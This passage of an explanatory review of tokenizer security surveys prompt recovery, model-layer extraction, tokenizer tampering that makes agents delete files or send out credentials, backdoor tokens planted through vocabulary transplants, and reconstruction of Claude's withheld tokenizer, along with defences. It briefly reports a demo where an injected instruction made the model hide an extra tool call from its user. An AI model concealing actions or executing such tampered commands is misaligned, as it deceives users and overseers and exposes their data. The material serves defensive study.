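Suhail and colleagues define the "exact" score as a check that the whole prompt is identical, but it can't be the share of prompts recovered perfectly. A perfectly recovered prompt scores 100 on their measure of token overlap, so the average overlap must be at least as high as that share. For Qwen, the average overlap is 63.6 and the "exact" score is 64.8. The "exact" score is probably another measure of partial overlap.

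They conclude that an attacker needs the tokenizer to recover a prompt exactly but not to recover its meaning. The results support the claim about meaning, since T5 scored highest on similarity despite using a different tokenizer. However, the similarity scores start from a high base, since another method scored 65 for similarity with an "exact" score below 1.

The claim about exact recovery depends partly on the team's definition of "exact" as the same sequence of token IDs. Someone who wants to copy a valuable prompt needs only the same words, which any tokenizer that preserves text can represent. Llama 2 also differs from Qwen3 in size, design and training, so the drop from 64.8 to 17 doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

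The paper does not test a defence. A service has to show users its replies, but it can limit bulk generation. One pass through Qwen's vocabulary takes about 38 million generated tokens, which would cost around $960 at $25 per million, and the training uses several passes. A provider could also look for accounts that submit one vocabulary entry after another. People who write prompts for public services can protect themselves more reliably by leaving secrets out of their prompts.

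### Part of a model from settings that take token IDs

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues copied the last layer of private models by using the setting that makes a chosen token ID more or less likely.

At each step, a model condenses the text so far into a list of internal numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a score, which determines its probability. Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, a and b, and three tokens with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are a, b and a + b. The third score is always the sum of the other two, so someone who collects enough scores can tell that the model has only two internal numbers. The same calculation recovers the matrix, apart from a choice of coordinates.

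Services normally showed the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. The team raised the likelihood of other tokens so that they appeared in the results, then worked out their original scores. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. This layer is only a small part of a model and cannot produce text without the rest.

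OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. A provider can block the cheapest form of the attack by refusing requests that both adjust token likelihoods and ask for probabilities, or by returning the probabilities from before the adjustment.

The attack needs valid token IDs but not the text each one stands for. IDs are normally consecutive whole numbers, so an attacker could try them in order and learn each token's text by making that token almost certain to appear in the reply. With a public tokenizer, the attacker can skip that work and match each row of the recovered matrix to its token.

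### Hidden models from token counts

Many companies resell access to other developers' models, and a customer may want to check that a reseller is providing the advertised model. An attacker may also want to identify a model, for instance to choose a suitable list of glitch tokens. Token counts can help identify a model, and they are easy to get because services usually report them for billing.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tests whether token counts can show that two models belong to the same family. It sends the same 30 texts to both models and subtracts one model's count from the other's for each text. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If five texts give differences of 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7, the score is 0.8. A hidden system prompt of fixed length adds the same number of tokens to every count, so it does not lower the score.

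Neither step requires a tokenizer, but with a public one, the investigator can calculate one set of counts offline and compare a hidden model with dozens of candidates without paying to query each candidate.

The test correctly classified all 12 pairs of models used to develop it. Pairs from the same family scored between 0.79 and 1.00 and unrelated pairs between 0.27 and 0.53, so Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs. Six gave no usable result because of rate limits, account restrictions or missing counts. Of the other six, the test classified both unrelated pairs correctly but recognised only two of the four related pairs. With so few related pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent.

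The two misses show that related models can have different counts. Two Qwen3.8 models scored 0.54. DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro passed the first round with 0.79, but later dated versions of both scored 0.43. A new tokenizer, a different chat template or a change in how the service counts tokens could each have caused this, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone. Repeated tests of one pair of Qwen3 models gave scores from 0.67 to 1.00, possibly because the reseller sent requests to different hosts.

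Matching counts do not prove a common origin either, because developers borrow tokenizers. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's, although different organisations trained them on different data. With the same message formatting, the two would give identical counts for ordinary prose. Their counts for indented code would not always match, because Phi-2's version has extra tokens for runs of spaces. The study's unrelated pairs scored too low to have shared a whole tokenizer, so it does not measure how often this would mislead an investigator. A dishonest reseller could also report the advertised model's counts.

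Matching counts are therefore good evidence that two services process text the same way, while a mismatch is a reason to investigate further. Providers can make identification harder by not reporting counts, as happened with some Gemini models in Chen's tests, but customers would then lose a way to check their bills.

### Fixes and the effect of withholding the tokenizer

Each attack has a different remedy, and none of the remedies depends on keeping the vocabulary secret.

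| What the attacker observes | Where to fix it | Would withholding the tokenizer have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes, to recover text | Padding, grouping tokens, or sending whole replies | No, the attacker can learn the splits as a customer |
| Packet sizes and timing, to recognise a topic | The same measures, or fake packets | No, the attack does not use the victim's tokenizer |
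| Cache activity | Constant-time lookups, or no multithreading | No, the victim's computer must have the files |
| Replies, to recover a prompt | Limits on bulk generation; no secrets in prompts | Only the recovery of exact token IDs |
| Probabilities adjusted by token ID | Limits on combining the two API features | No, the attacker can try IDs in order |
| Token counts | Omitting counts, at the customer's expense | No, the attacker can compare two services directly |

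Withholding the tokenizer would still have slowed some of these attacks. The eavesdropper who trained on 570,000 published replies would have needed to learn from the service how it splits text, and the provider could have noticed the extra traffic. Padding protects users even from an eavesdropper who has already learned the splits.

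## When the tokenizer file itself is altered

The attacks described so far leave the tokenizer as its developer released it, but an attacker who can change the files has other options. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (who can read a file) from integrity (whether the copy in use is the one the developer released). Publishing a tokenizer gives up its confidentiality but doesn't let outsiders change the developer's copy.

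Tokenizers are vulnerable to tampering because people run local copies. Tokenizer files are mostly plain text, so any person or program with permission to write to the folder can edit them without special tools. Tampering would matter just as much if the vocabulary contained nothing secret.

People who run downloaded models face most of the risk. If someone altered the copy of o200k_base on a GPT-5 customer's laptop, the customer's local token counts might be wrong, but OpenAI's service would still load its own files. *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak* (Culafi, 2026) likewise reports that altering a local file does not affect models run through Hugging Face's hosted service. However, a company that runs a downloaded model with an altered tokenizer can expose its own customers to the effects.

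A tokenizer also includes a program, which an attacker can imitate. OffSeq's *MAL-2026-10163* describes a fake package called "llama-tokenizer" that tokenized text correctly while downloading and running malicious software. Even someone who installed it just to count tokens would have been at risk.

### Different text for the user and the model

Suppose a café's ordering model has only three tokens: "tea" is 0, "coffee" is 1 and " please" is 2. A customer types "tea please". The table shows what happens after different changes to the tokenizer if the model's weights stay the same.

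| Change | IDs the model receives | Order the model processes | Text on screen if the model repeats the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2 | Tea | "tea please" |
| "tea" and "coffee" swap IDs | 1, 2 | Coffee | "tea please" |
| "tea" and "coffee" both have ID 1 | 1, 2 | Coffee | Either drink, depending on the software |
| Only decoding changes, so 0 becomes "coffee" | 0, 2 | Tea | "coffee please" |

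Swapping the token IDs for "tea" and "coffee" is the hardest change to notice. The customer sees "tea please" in both the order and the confirmation, but any price the model calculates is for coffee. A log of the text would also look normal, so an investigator would need a log of the token IDs to find the fault.

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, described this problem in *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*. Bishop (2024) summarised it that June in *Ensuring Integrity*. NVIDIA's example gives "deny" the ID of "allow" in BERT's tokenizer, so the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". Common software does not check that each ID belongs to only one string. Such a check would catch this example, but it would miss a change that swapped the IDs of two words. NVIDIA shows how the IDs change but does not report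 a test of how a model responded.

### HiddenLayer's tests

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested a similar edit on Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes three demonstrations that each replaced the text of one vocabulary entry. The model still predicted the original ID, but the tokenizer decoded it into different text.

| Entry changed | Effect |
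|---|---|
| Punctuation that appears in every web address | Requests went through a server that could record them |
| A command that lists files | The agent's software received a command to delete a file |
| The bracket that ends a list of tool calls | Each tool call came with a second one, which could send out passwords and access keys |

According to Divyanshu, the attack works with SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF, three common formats for model files. It also survives fine-tuning, which changes the weights but does not rebuild the vocabulary. Models derived from the altered one therefore inherit the edit unless their developers replace the tokenizer with a clean copy.

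These are the company's own findings, and it gives no success rates or number of trials. The altered text appears wherever the model uses the token, including in its replies, so the attacks are easier to notice than some accounts suggest. Holmes (2026), for example, writes in *Tampered Tokenizers* that the model's conversation remains completely normal, but in the second demonstration the model's report to the user named the deletion command. In the third, the server hid the extra tool call by sending back an instruction not to mention it, so the concealment depended on a successful prompt injection.

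HiddenLayer's Kasimir Schulz told Culafi in May 2026 that there were "no public, freely available automated scanners" for this problem. His claim doesn't cover commercial tools and may be going out of date. Layerfault's *tokenizer-security-suite* provides clean and altered tokenizers for testing a scanner, although the developers still list its tokenizer rules as candidates. A company can also detect a changed file without a specialised scanner if it has a trusted copy of the tokenizer to compare it with.

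### Borrowed vocabularies

Developers sometimes add tokens from one model's vocabulary to another model, for instance before combining the two. This is called tokenizer transplantation. The receiving model, called the base, has no embedding rows for the new tokens, so the software has to create them.

One common method requires no training. It finds a weighted sum of the donor model's rows for tokens both models share that reproduces the donor's row for the new token. It then applies the same weights to the base model's rows for those shared tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that an attacker can design a token that is harmless in the donor but disruptive in the base.

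Suppose the donor and base models share two tokens, p and q. Their rows are (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. The attacker gives the donor a third token with the row (0, 0.5), which equals 5p − 5q. In the base, the same combination equals (5, −5). As in the attack on a model's last layer, a token's score is found by multiplying each value in its row by the model's matching internal number and adding the results.

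| Model | Typical internal numbers | Score of p | Score of q | Score of the added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 10 |

If each model picks its highest-scoring token, the donor never picks the added token and the base always does. The real attack works on the same principle with many more numbers. The attacker must alter the donor's tokenizer and add one row to its embedding table, but doesn't need to touch the base or the transplant software.

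Liu and colleagues tested all 20 possible pairs of five small models, with each model serving as both donor and base. They used three sets of 256 prompts and counted the replies that contained the added token. In 10 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the base's replies on one or more prompt sets, but in no more than 5 per cent of the donor's replies on any set. In four other pairs, the attack almost completely failed, with the token appearing in fewer than 2 per cent of the base's replies.

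The team also attacked 13 bases with one Gemma 2 donor, adding a different row for each base. For eight of the bases, the token appeared in over 99 per cent of replies on average. In a separate test, they put five such tokens into a single donor, and all five bases produced at least one of the tokens in every reply on one or more prompt sets. They argue that a donor could carry many more, but did not test this.

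Ordinary tests of the donor would not reveal the attack. Gemma 2's accuracy on a general knowledge test was 58 per cent with or without the added token. A scanner for under-trained tokens, based on Land and Bartolo's work, missed the added token in all 20 pairs.

Testing the base model would often be more useful, because many of the transplants damaged it even without an attack. Transplanting tokens from an unaltered Gemma 2 model raised a Qwen3 model's perplexity on ordinary text from 26 to 596 (lower is better). With the attacker's token, it was 602. A careful developer would have rejected both versions. The attack succeeded in 10 of the 20 pairs, but only one of those 10 transplants would have kept perplexity within 25 per cent of its original value without the attacker's token.

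However, the attack can also work when the transplant is good. In a larger set of 65 pairs, Liu and colleagues found six where an unaltered donor did little harm to the base, yet the attacker's token appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of replies on the worst prompt set. Anyone reading a few of these replies would probably notice a strange word, but a small tag that looked like part of the service's formatting could go unnoticed for longer.

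Fine-tuning does not reliably fix the problem. It suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the new training data, and in one test the token still appeared in more than 87 per cent of continuations of Wikipedia text. Merging the base model with a clean model did not help. It is safer to test the added tokens before deployment and remove any that the model does not need.

### Accidental version drift

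A tokenizer can also change without an attacker. An engineer might copy the file from another project or download the latest version without checking what changed. Verma and Zhang's *When Tokenizers Drift* uses the term "tokenization drift" for both accidental and deliberate changes, since either can raise costs while the weights stay the same.

In a test for the security company Trend Micro, researchers altered the merge rules used with five small models and ran the original and altered tokenizers on the same text. The altered tokenizers produced 100 to 128 per cent more tokens per character. With GPT-2's tokenizer, a limit of 4,000 tokens allowed about 12,500 characters of English before the change and about 5,900 after it.

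| Language, GPT-2 | Tokens per character before | Tokens per character after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.321 | 0.681 | 112% |
| Chinese | 0.460 | 0.984 | 114% |
| Hindi | 0.875 | 1.531 | 75% |

By Verma and Zhang's own figures, Hindi had a smaller percentage increase than English, although they write that Chinese and Hindi both had larger ones. Hindi still gained the most tokens per character, so its users would pay the most extra for a text of the same length. Because the change was deliberate, the test does not show how often such drift happens. It also did not measure whether the models' answers got worse.

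A recommended check is to record the normal number of tokens per character for a fixed set of sentences and raise an alarm if it changes by more than 10 to 15 per cent. This should catch drift that raises costs, whatever its cause. It would miss the swap of "tea" and "coffee", which leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

An attacker or a legitimate update may have changed the file, so the first step is to look for a documented release that accounts for every difference. If there is none, the operator can restore the earlier file while investigating, provided the model still uses the same vocabulary.

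### What each check misses

No single check covers the whole route from the developer's computer to the running model.

| Check | What it detects or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Switching to a later version without noticing | Files already altered in that version; edits to the local copy |
| Checksum | Any change since someone recorded the checksum | Earlier changes |
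| Signature | Changes since signing; files from an unexpected signer | Harmful files signed by a trusted publisher |
| Comparison with a reference copy | Every difference in the parts compared | An altered reference; parts left out of the comparison |
| Round-trip test | Text that changes after encoding and decoding | Swapped entries; malicious program code |
| Restricted write access | Edits by people or programs without permission | Files altered before download |

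Pinning, which means always loading one specified version instead of the latest, could have partly protected some users in a recent case. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of about 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. These models used altered chat templates, which GGUF files store alongside the tokenizer's data, rather than altered vocabularies. In one campaign, the uploader published two models with malware hidden in their files and later changed their templates so that the models' replies told users to run a command that started the malware. A user who had pinned the earlier version would have avoided the new template but still had the hidden malware on their computer.

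A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character almost certainly changes it. The checksum is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that a malicious imitation of an OpenAI release became one of Hugging Face's top trending repositories, with 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer said the figure was almost certainly inflated. A checksum recorded from that repository would only have confirmed that the user still had the attacker's files.

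An attacker can also change a file after it has been checked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw in software for loading image models that let an attacker change a repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the safety check and the download of the code. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaw. For the same reason, a tokenizer check should cover the exact bytes the program is about to load. NVIDIA notes that an attacker could also make the software load its files from a different folder, which a check of the usual folder would miss.

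A digital signature lets users verify who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Holmes recommends free software that signs all of a model's files together, so nobody can replace the tokenizer alone without invalidating the signature. But an attacker can sign a harmful model too. As Schulz told Culafi, checksums and signatures work if a model has already proved safe. Holmes considers adoption the main obstacle, because the tools exist but few model developers use them consistently.

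A round-trip test encodes text, decodes it and compares the result with the original. The swapped tokenizer passes, since "tea" becomes 1 and then "tea" again. A better test compares the IDs with known correct values. For o200k_base, "tiktoken is great!" should produce the six IDs listed in the first section. This test checks only six of about 200,000 entries, so an attacker could change another entry and the tokenizer would still pass.

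Checking the tokenizer can't detect altered weights. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack in which a contractor trains a model to write its replies with more tokens than necessary, which makes the model more expensive to run. The contractor leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so its checksum still matches. The operator would need to check the weights too, or measure how many tokens the model uses for its replies.

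Operators can also limit the damage if a check fails. Holmes advises restricting which tools an agent can use and which credentials it can read. An altered tokenizer could still insert a command into the model's output, but that command could not send out a password the agent can't read.

### Why a public reference copy helps

If the developer publishes a reference copy, anyone can compare a downloaded tokenizer with it entry by entry. A checksum can confirm that two files are identical, but it cannot show where they differ. The difference might be one altered command or just a new layout that leaves every token and ID unchanged.

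A full comparison is especially useful for derived models, whose developers often have good reasons to change the tokenizer. Suppose a developer adds 20 tokens to a vocabulary of 128,000. The checksum no longer matches the original, but a reviewer who compares the two vocabularies can confirm that the first 128,000 entries are unchanged and inspect only the 20 new ones. The reviewer also has to compare the merge list, splitting rules, special tokens and chat template, because a change to any of these can alter what the model receives.

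A public copy also lets people outside the company look for tampering. If a researcher finds an altered version of Llama's tokenizer in a popular repository, others can confirm the finding by comparing that file with a reference copy, without access to Meta's systems. They should get the reference copy directly from Meta, since two copies from the same compromised source would match. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends reproducible builds, which let outsiders rebuild a file and compare it with the release. For a tokenizer, the developer would have to publish the training text and the exact software settings as well as the finished files.

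## Whether withholding a tokenizer protects anything

Keeping a tokenizer secret makes sense only if a public tokenizer helps attackers, withholding it removes that help, and the protection outweighs what everyone else loses. The earlier sections largely support the first condition. With a public tokenizer, an attacker can estimate the mix of training data, look for traces of particular websites, list possible glitch tokens and test inputs against a filter, all without contacting the developer.

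Tokenizer access control is any restriction on who can obtain or query a tokenizer, or on which parts of it a developer releases. Withholding the tokenizer is the strictest form. Several people have tried to reconstruct tokenizers without the files, so there is good evidence on how much stays hidden when a developer withholds them.

### Early reconstructions

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes an attack that recovered GPT-2's vocabulary without access to any tokens or token counts. The attack exploits the limit on how many tokens a model can read, since some systems cut off any input beyond that limit.

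Suppose a service keeps only the last ten tokens of a message. An attacker sends a memorable one-token word, then eight other one-token words, then a string to test. If the string is one token, the message fits and the model can repeat the first word. If it is two tokens, the service cuts off the first word, so the model cannot repeat it.

GPT-2's tokenizer was already public, so the team could check the results. The attack needed about 820 million queries.

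| Longest tokens recovered | Queries so far | Tokens recovered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 647,079 | 6,773 |
| 5 bytes | 21,385,519 | 21,224 |
| 8 bytes | 203,113,848 | 38,604 |
| 12 bytes | 565,643,235 | 48,306 |
| 21 bytes | 814,622,879 | 49,475 |

The paper lists a query count for each token length without saying whether the counts are cumulative. They almost certainly are, because they add up to about 9 billion, eleven times the total number of queries. The attack therefore looks more practical than the total suggests, since the attacker had the tokens of two to five bytes, 43 per cent of those in the table, after less than 3 per cent of the queries.

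In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (2024), Rando and Tramèr found a way to see Claude 3's tokens directly. They asked the model to repeat a text and recorded the pieces of the streamed reply, each of which seemed to be one token. To check this, they limited the reply to one token and then to two, and got "as" and then "asdf". The token count Anthropic reported was always three more than the number of pieces.

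This method shows where each token begins and ends, which a token count does not. But the user has to pay for the model to write out every text, and the model has to copy it exactly. The method also fails if the service sends several tokens together.

### Reconstruction from token counts

Anthropic's token-counting endpoint made it much easier to reconstruct Claude's tokenizer. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* explains the method behind ctoc, a program that estimates Claude's token counts offline. The endpoint counts the tokens that wrap a message as well as the text. A message containing only "a" counts as 8 tokens, so the wrapper takes 7, and any other string that counts as 8 is probably a single token too. ctoc's developer tested 276,640 strings and found 36,495 tokens.

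About 93 per cent of those tokens came from lists of other companies' tokens, including about 29,000 from GPT-4's older vocabulary. Tokenizers trained on similar text learn many of the same tokens, so ctoc needed about eight tests for each token it found. The attack on GPT-2 had no counts to work with and needed about 16,000 queries per token. How much a company protects by withholding its tokenizer therefore depends partly on what its competitors publish.

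The service's processing caused some errors at first. It removed line breaks at the end of a message, so 683 strings ending in a line break looked like single tokens when they were not. It also added a token to messages that began with a digit, which hid 1,006 real tokens, mostly three-digit numbers. The developer fixed both problems by placing each string between two copies of a symbol that never merges with the text next to it.

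ctoc counts the tokens in a new text by repeatedly taking the longest recovered token that matches. Anthropic's count was 95 to 96 per cent of ctoc's for two sets of code and documentation, one of them ctoc's own source code, and 99 per cent for five samples of English prose. ctoc counts slightly too many tokens because its vocabulary is missing some. The developer confirmed this on two files, where even the split with the fewest recovered tokens had more tokens than Anthropic counted.

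Testing more strings produced few new tokens. According to *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, a modified version of ctoc tested about 485,000 strings and kept 38,360. If that version built on ctoc's original results, about 208,000 extra tests added fewer than 1,900 tokens.

A program called *ctok* is more accurate. It comes from the GitHub account "sanderland", which apparently belongs to the Sander Land who studied under-trained tokens with Bartolo. Its vocabulary for Claude 3 through Opus 4.6 has 48,813 pieces, and its vocabulary for Opus 4.7 and later has 15,283. The smaller vocabulary fits Willison's finding that Opus 4.7 uses more tokens for the same text. For example, "hello" is one piece in the older vocabulary and two in the newer one.

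| Test texts | Used to build the program? | Exact counts, older vocabulary | Exact counts, newer vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 350 languages | Yes | 962,053 of 962,054 | 962,054 of 962,054 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 501 languages | Yes, since August 2026 | 501 of 501 | 501 of 501 |
| Rosetta Code, main sample | Yes | 1,741 of 1,741 | 1,741 of 1,741 |
| Rosetta Code, separate sample | No | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
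| MultiPL-E, 22 programming languages | No | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

Only the last two rows test the program on text that its developer did not use to build it. With no errors in 250 documents, the true error rate for similar documents is probably below about 1.2 per cent. However, both tests consist of programming material, and one comes from the same website as text used to build the program. The results for hundreds of human languages show that the vocabulary fits the data it came from, which is weaker evidence of how well the program handles new prose.

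According to the program's figures, the wrapper for Opus 4.7 takes 11 tokens, and a separate measurement supports this. In *New Claude tokenizer notes* (2026), a user describes sending the new tokenizer 80,000 copies of the letter "x" in April and getting a count of 80,011. The figures match exactly if each "x" is one token.

### What token counts do not show

A correct token count does not show where one token ends and the next begins. If a vocabulary contains "now", "here", "no" and "where", the word "nowhere" could split into "now" and "here" or into "no" and "where", and the count is two either way. *ctok* therefore presents its split as one valid possibility, without claiming that Anthropic's tokenizer produces the same one.

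The ctoc developer proposes testing for a token boundary by cutting the text at some point, counting the tokens in each part, and checking whether the counts add up to the count for the whole. The developer says they add up if and only if the cut is at a boundary, but this is too strong. For "nowhere", they add up at both possible cuts, although only one can be a real boundary.

Token counts also reveal little about merge order, though they give occasional hints. With the merge list in the first section, "quantize" takes three tokens although the vocabulary could spell it with two, so an earlier merge must have prevented the shorter split. The ctoc developer thinks someone with enough of this evidence might be able to partly reconstruct a merge list, but has not tried it.

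The newer reconstruction, *ctok*, suggests that there may be few such hints. It always splits a text into the fewest pieces its vocabulary allows, so if Claude's tokenizer were ordinary BPE, *ctok* should sometimes count too few tokens. It never did in more than two million stored measurements for each vocabulary, so Claude's tokenizer may choose the fewest tokens instead of replaying merges. This is not proof, because the developer selected pieces to fit most of those measurements and could have left out any piece that made the count too low.

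The gaps in a reconstruction hinder some attacks much more than others.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the count endpoint provides |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the data mixture | The merge order | Only a rough substitute |
| Testing for one website | Whether its unusual strings are tokens | Usually a direct answer for each string |
| Finding glitch tokens | A list of candidates | Most of a list |
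| Evading a characters-per-token filter | The token count | The exact count |
| Finding text that a filter and the model split differently | Token boundaries | Boundaries only where one split is possible |
| Using settings that take token IDs | The ID of each token | Nothing |

An attacker without the merge order could still use token counts to measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each language. However, in Hayase and colleagues' tests, estimates of the training data mixture based on compactness were far less accurate than those based on merge order. Withholding the merge order therefore gives real protection against mixture inference.

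Withholding a tokenizer gives less protection against membership inference. Because ctoc's developer tested mostly strings that other companies' tokenizers contain, the reconstructed vocabularies probably lack many rare tokens, which are the best evidence that a particular website was in the training data. However, an investigator interested in one website does not need the whole vocabulary. The cookery website's owner could submit the founder's surname to the count endpoint and see whether it is a single token. The owner would still have to estimate how likely that result would be if the website had not been in the training data, and would have to guess how Anthropic trained the tokenizer to build realistic shadow tokenizers.

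Anthropic's change to a much smaller vocabulary may protect individual websites better than secrecy does. Tong and colleagues' best attacks were less accurate against tokenizers with smaller vocabularies. A string would have to be far more common to enter a vocabulary of about 15,000 tokens, so few tokens would depend on a single website. However, nobody has tested the attacks on Claude's tokenizer.

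### Limits on counting services

Anthropic's rate limits, as of October 2025, would have slowed ctoc's tests only slightly. The 276,640 requests would take about 46 hours at the lowest limit of 100 a minute and 35 minutes at the highest limit of 8,000 a minute. The attack on GPT-2 would take 71 days even at the highest limit.

A stricter limit would also affect ordinary customers. If each account could make only 1,000 requests a day, a customer who needed counts for 10,000 passages would have to wait ten days. Repeating ctoc's tests would take nine months with one account, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish in four weeks. The attacker could also put many strings into one request. According to *New Claude tokenizer notes*, the endpoint accepted requests of up to about 30 million tokens.

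Large requests also make rounding ineffective. Suppose the service rounds every count to the nearest 100, and an attacker submits a string repeated 1,000 times with a one-token separator after each copy. The count is about 2,000 if the string is one token and about 3,000 if it is two, so the attacker can still tell which it is after rounding. The service could reject long texts to prevent this, but customers need counts for long texts more than for short ones.

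Closing the free endpoint would not help much either, because paid replies normally report the number of tokens used. The software company OpenReplay writes that Anthropic bases its bills on those figures, so rounding them would make the bills harder to check. Repeating ctoc's tests as paid requests would cost about $24 at Opus 4.7's prices, assuming each request uses 12 input tokens and one output token.

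### New tokenizers and releases without merge lists

A developer could make a reconstruction obsolete by changing the tokenizer. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, though its stated reason was to improve how the model processes text, not to keep the tokenizer secret. Users began probing the new tokenizer in April 2026, and within months *ctok* matched all 962,054 Goldfish counts, which suggests that changing a tokenizer restores secrecy only briefly.

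Changing a tokenizer is much harder than changing a password, because the model needs more training to use a new vocabulary. Developers therefore tend to use the same tokenizer for several models. According to the program, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 share Opus 4.7's vocabulary, so one reconstruction applies to all of them.

A developer could also publish the vocabulary but withhold the merge list. Sawada and Goyal's 2025 study suggests that the model would still work well without it. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, trained with an ordinary merge list, on text encoded in other ways. Choosing the longest matching tokens or the fewest tokens had little effect on its performance. Shuffling the merge list did more damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 65.6 to 61.7 per cent, and a measure of how closely the model's writing resembled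 human text fell from 0.904 to 0.245.

Sawada and Goyal conclude that developers could stop using merge lists without retraining their models. But deleting the list does not hide the merge order if the token IDs follow it, as they do in the first section's toy vocabulary. An outsider can find the merge behind "hug" by encoding it using only tokens with lower IDs, which gives "h" and "ug". The same step splits "pun" into "p" and "un", and repeating it for every merged token recovers the whole list.

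OpenAI's tokenizers work this way. The file for o200k_base, GPT-4o's tokenizer, has no separate merge list. It gives each token a number that serves as both its ID and its place in the merge order, which let Hayase and colleagues analyse the tokenizer's merges.

To hide the order, the developer would have to publish the tokens alphabetically, or renumber them and rearrange the model's embedding rows to match. Even then, an outsider could work out part of the order. For instance, "hug" must have come after "ug", and common strings usually come before rare ones. It is unclear how accurate a mixture estimate from this partial order would be.

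Removing the merge order would do little to prevent membership inference. Vocabulary Overlap only compares which tokens exist, so it would work as before. The rare-token attack also requires encoding the website's text, which an attacker could do by longest match. The removal would weaken Frequency Estimation most, because that attack estimates how rare a token is from its place in the merge order.

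An alphabetical vocabulary would preserve most of the benefits of publication if the developer's own service also encoded text by longest match. Customers could then count tokens exactly offline, and researchers could search the vocabulary. If the service kept using merges, offline counts would sometimes be wrong.

### A shared secret and a per-user key

All of a model's users share one tokenizer, so one person who reconstructs it can reveal it to everyone. A separate key for each user limits this damage. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses such a key with a public tokenizer to hide a customer's text from the company that runs the model.

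In the café's three-token vocabulary from the previous section, the customer's secret key swaps "tea" and "coffee", so an order for "tea please" leaves the computer as "coffee please". The customer has used the company's training service to train a private version of the model to read "coffee" as tea. If the model replies "coffee", the customer's computer changes it back to "tea". The real system uses a different secret mapping for each user, covering more than 100,000 tokens. It pairs words that look different but have related meanings, so the model can learn the new language more easily.

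Kim and Kang report that attackers recovered less than 0.22 per cent of the hidden tokens, even with the trained model's weights. Kim and Kang do not claim a formal guarantee, and the protection ends if someone obtains the key.

The method makes a model much less capable. Kim and Kang write that four models kept over 81 per cent of their normal performance on average, but several of the tests are multiple choice, so the models would get many answers right by guessing. On MMLU, which offers four answers per question, Llama 3 8B fell from 67.3 to 46.6 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Each user also needs a separately trained model, which costs a few hundred dollars through a commercial service.

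The translation may also introduce errors. It is lossless only if the disguised text splits back into the same tokens, though Kim and Kang describe it as lossless by construction. In the toy vocabulary, if the key produced "u" followed by "g", the service would read them as the single token "ug", and the original text would be lost.

If an AlienLM key leaks, only one customer loses protection, and that customer can choose a new key and train the model again. AlienLM protects the customer's text, but it does not hide what the tokenizer reveals about its training data. A company may also refuse to allow AlienLM, because its safety filters could not read the requests.

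### Costs for customers and researchers

When a company withholds its tokenizer, customers can still use a token-counting endpoint to notice large changes, as Willison did with Opus 4.7. But they cannot check a bill independently.

*ctok*, a reconstructed tokenizer, partly fills this gap by letting a customer estimate a bill offline and count the tokens in a confidential document without sending it to anyone. But the program can fall behind Anthropic's changes. Its developer notes that it does not yet account for the two extra tokens that Opus 5.5 adds to each message compared with Opus 5. Two tokens hardly affect the cost of a long document, but such discrepancies would make an unofficial count weak evidence in a dispute.

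Withholding tokenizers similarly limits language audits. Somide made only spot checks of Claude and Gemini. A researcher could now search a reconstructed vocabulary to learn why Claude needs many tokens for some language, but a token's absence there would not prove that the real vocabulary lacks it. This uncertainty is a serious problem with ctoc, whose developer had tested only about 28,000 of 392,000 candidate strings with non-English characters.

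These limitations hurt auditors more than attackers. An attacker looking for glitch tokens can try a list that is 90 per cent complete and keep whatever works. A researcher who accuses a company of neglecting a language, or a customer who disputes a bill, needs evidence that the company cannot dismiss as an error in someone else's software. Withholding a tokenizer also makes outsiders less likely to find faults such as the polluted Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

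Withholding a tokenizer removes the public reference copy that people could use to detect tampering. This matters less for closed models, because customers of a hosted service do not supply the tokenizer it runs.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher system. Security specialists now widely apply this principle by assuming that attackers will learn how a system works.

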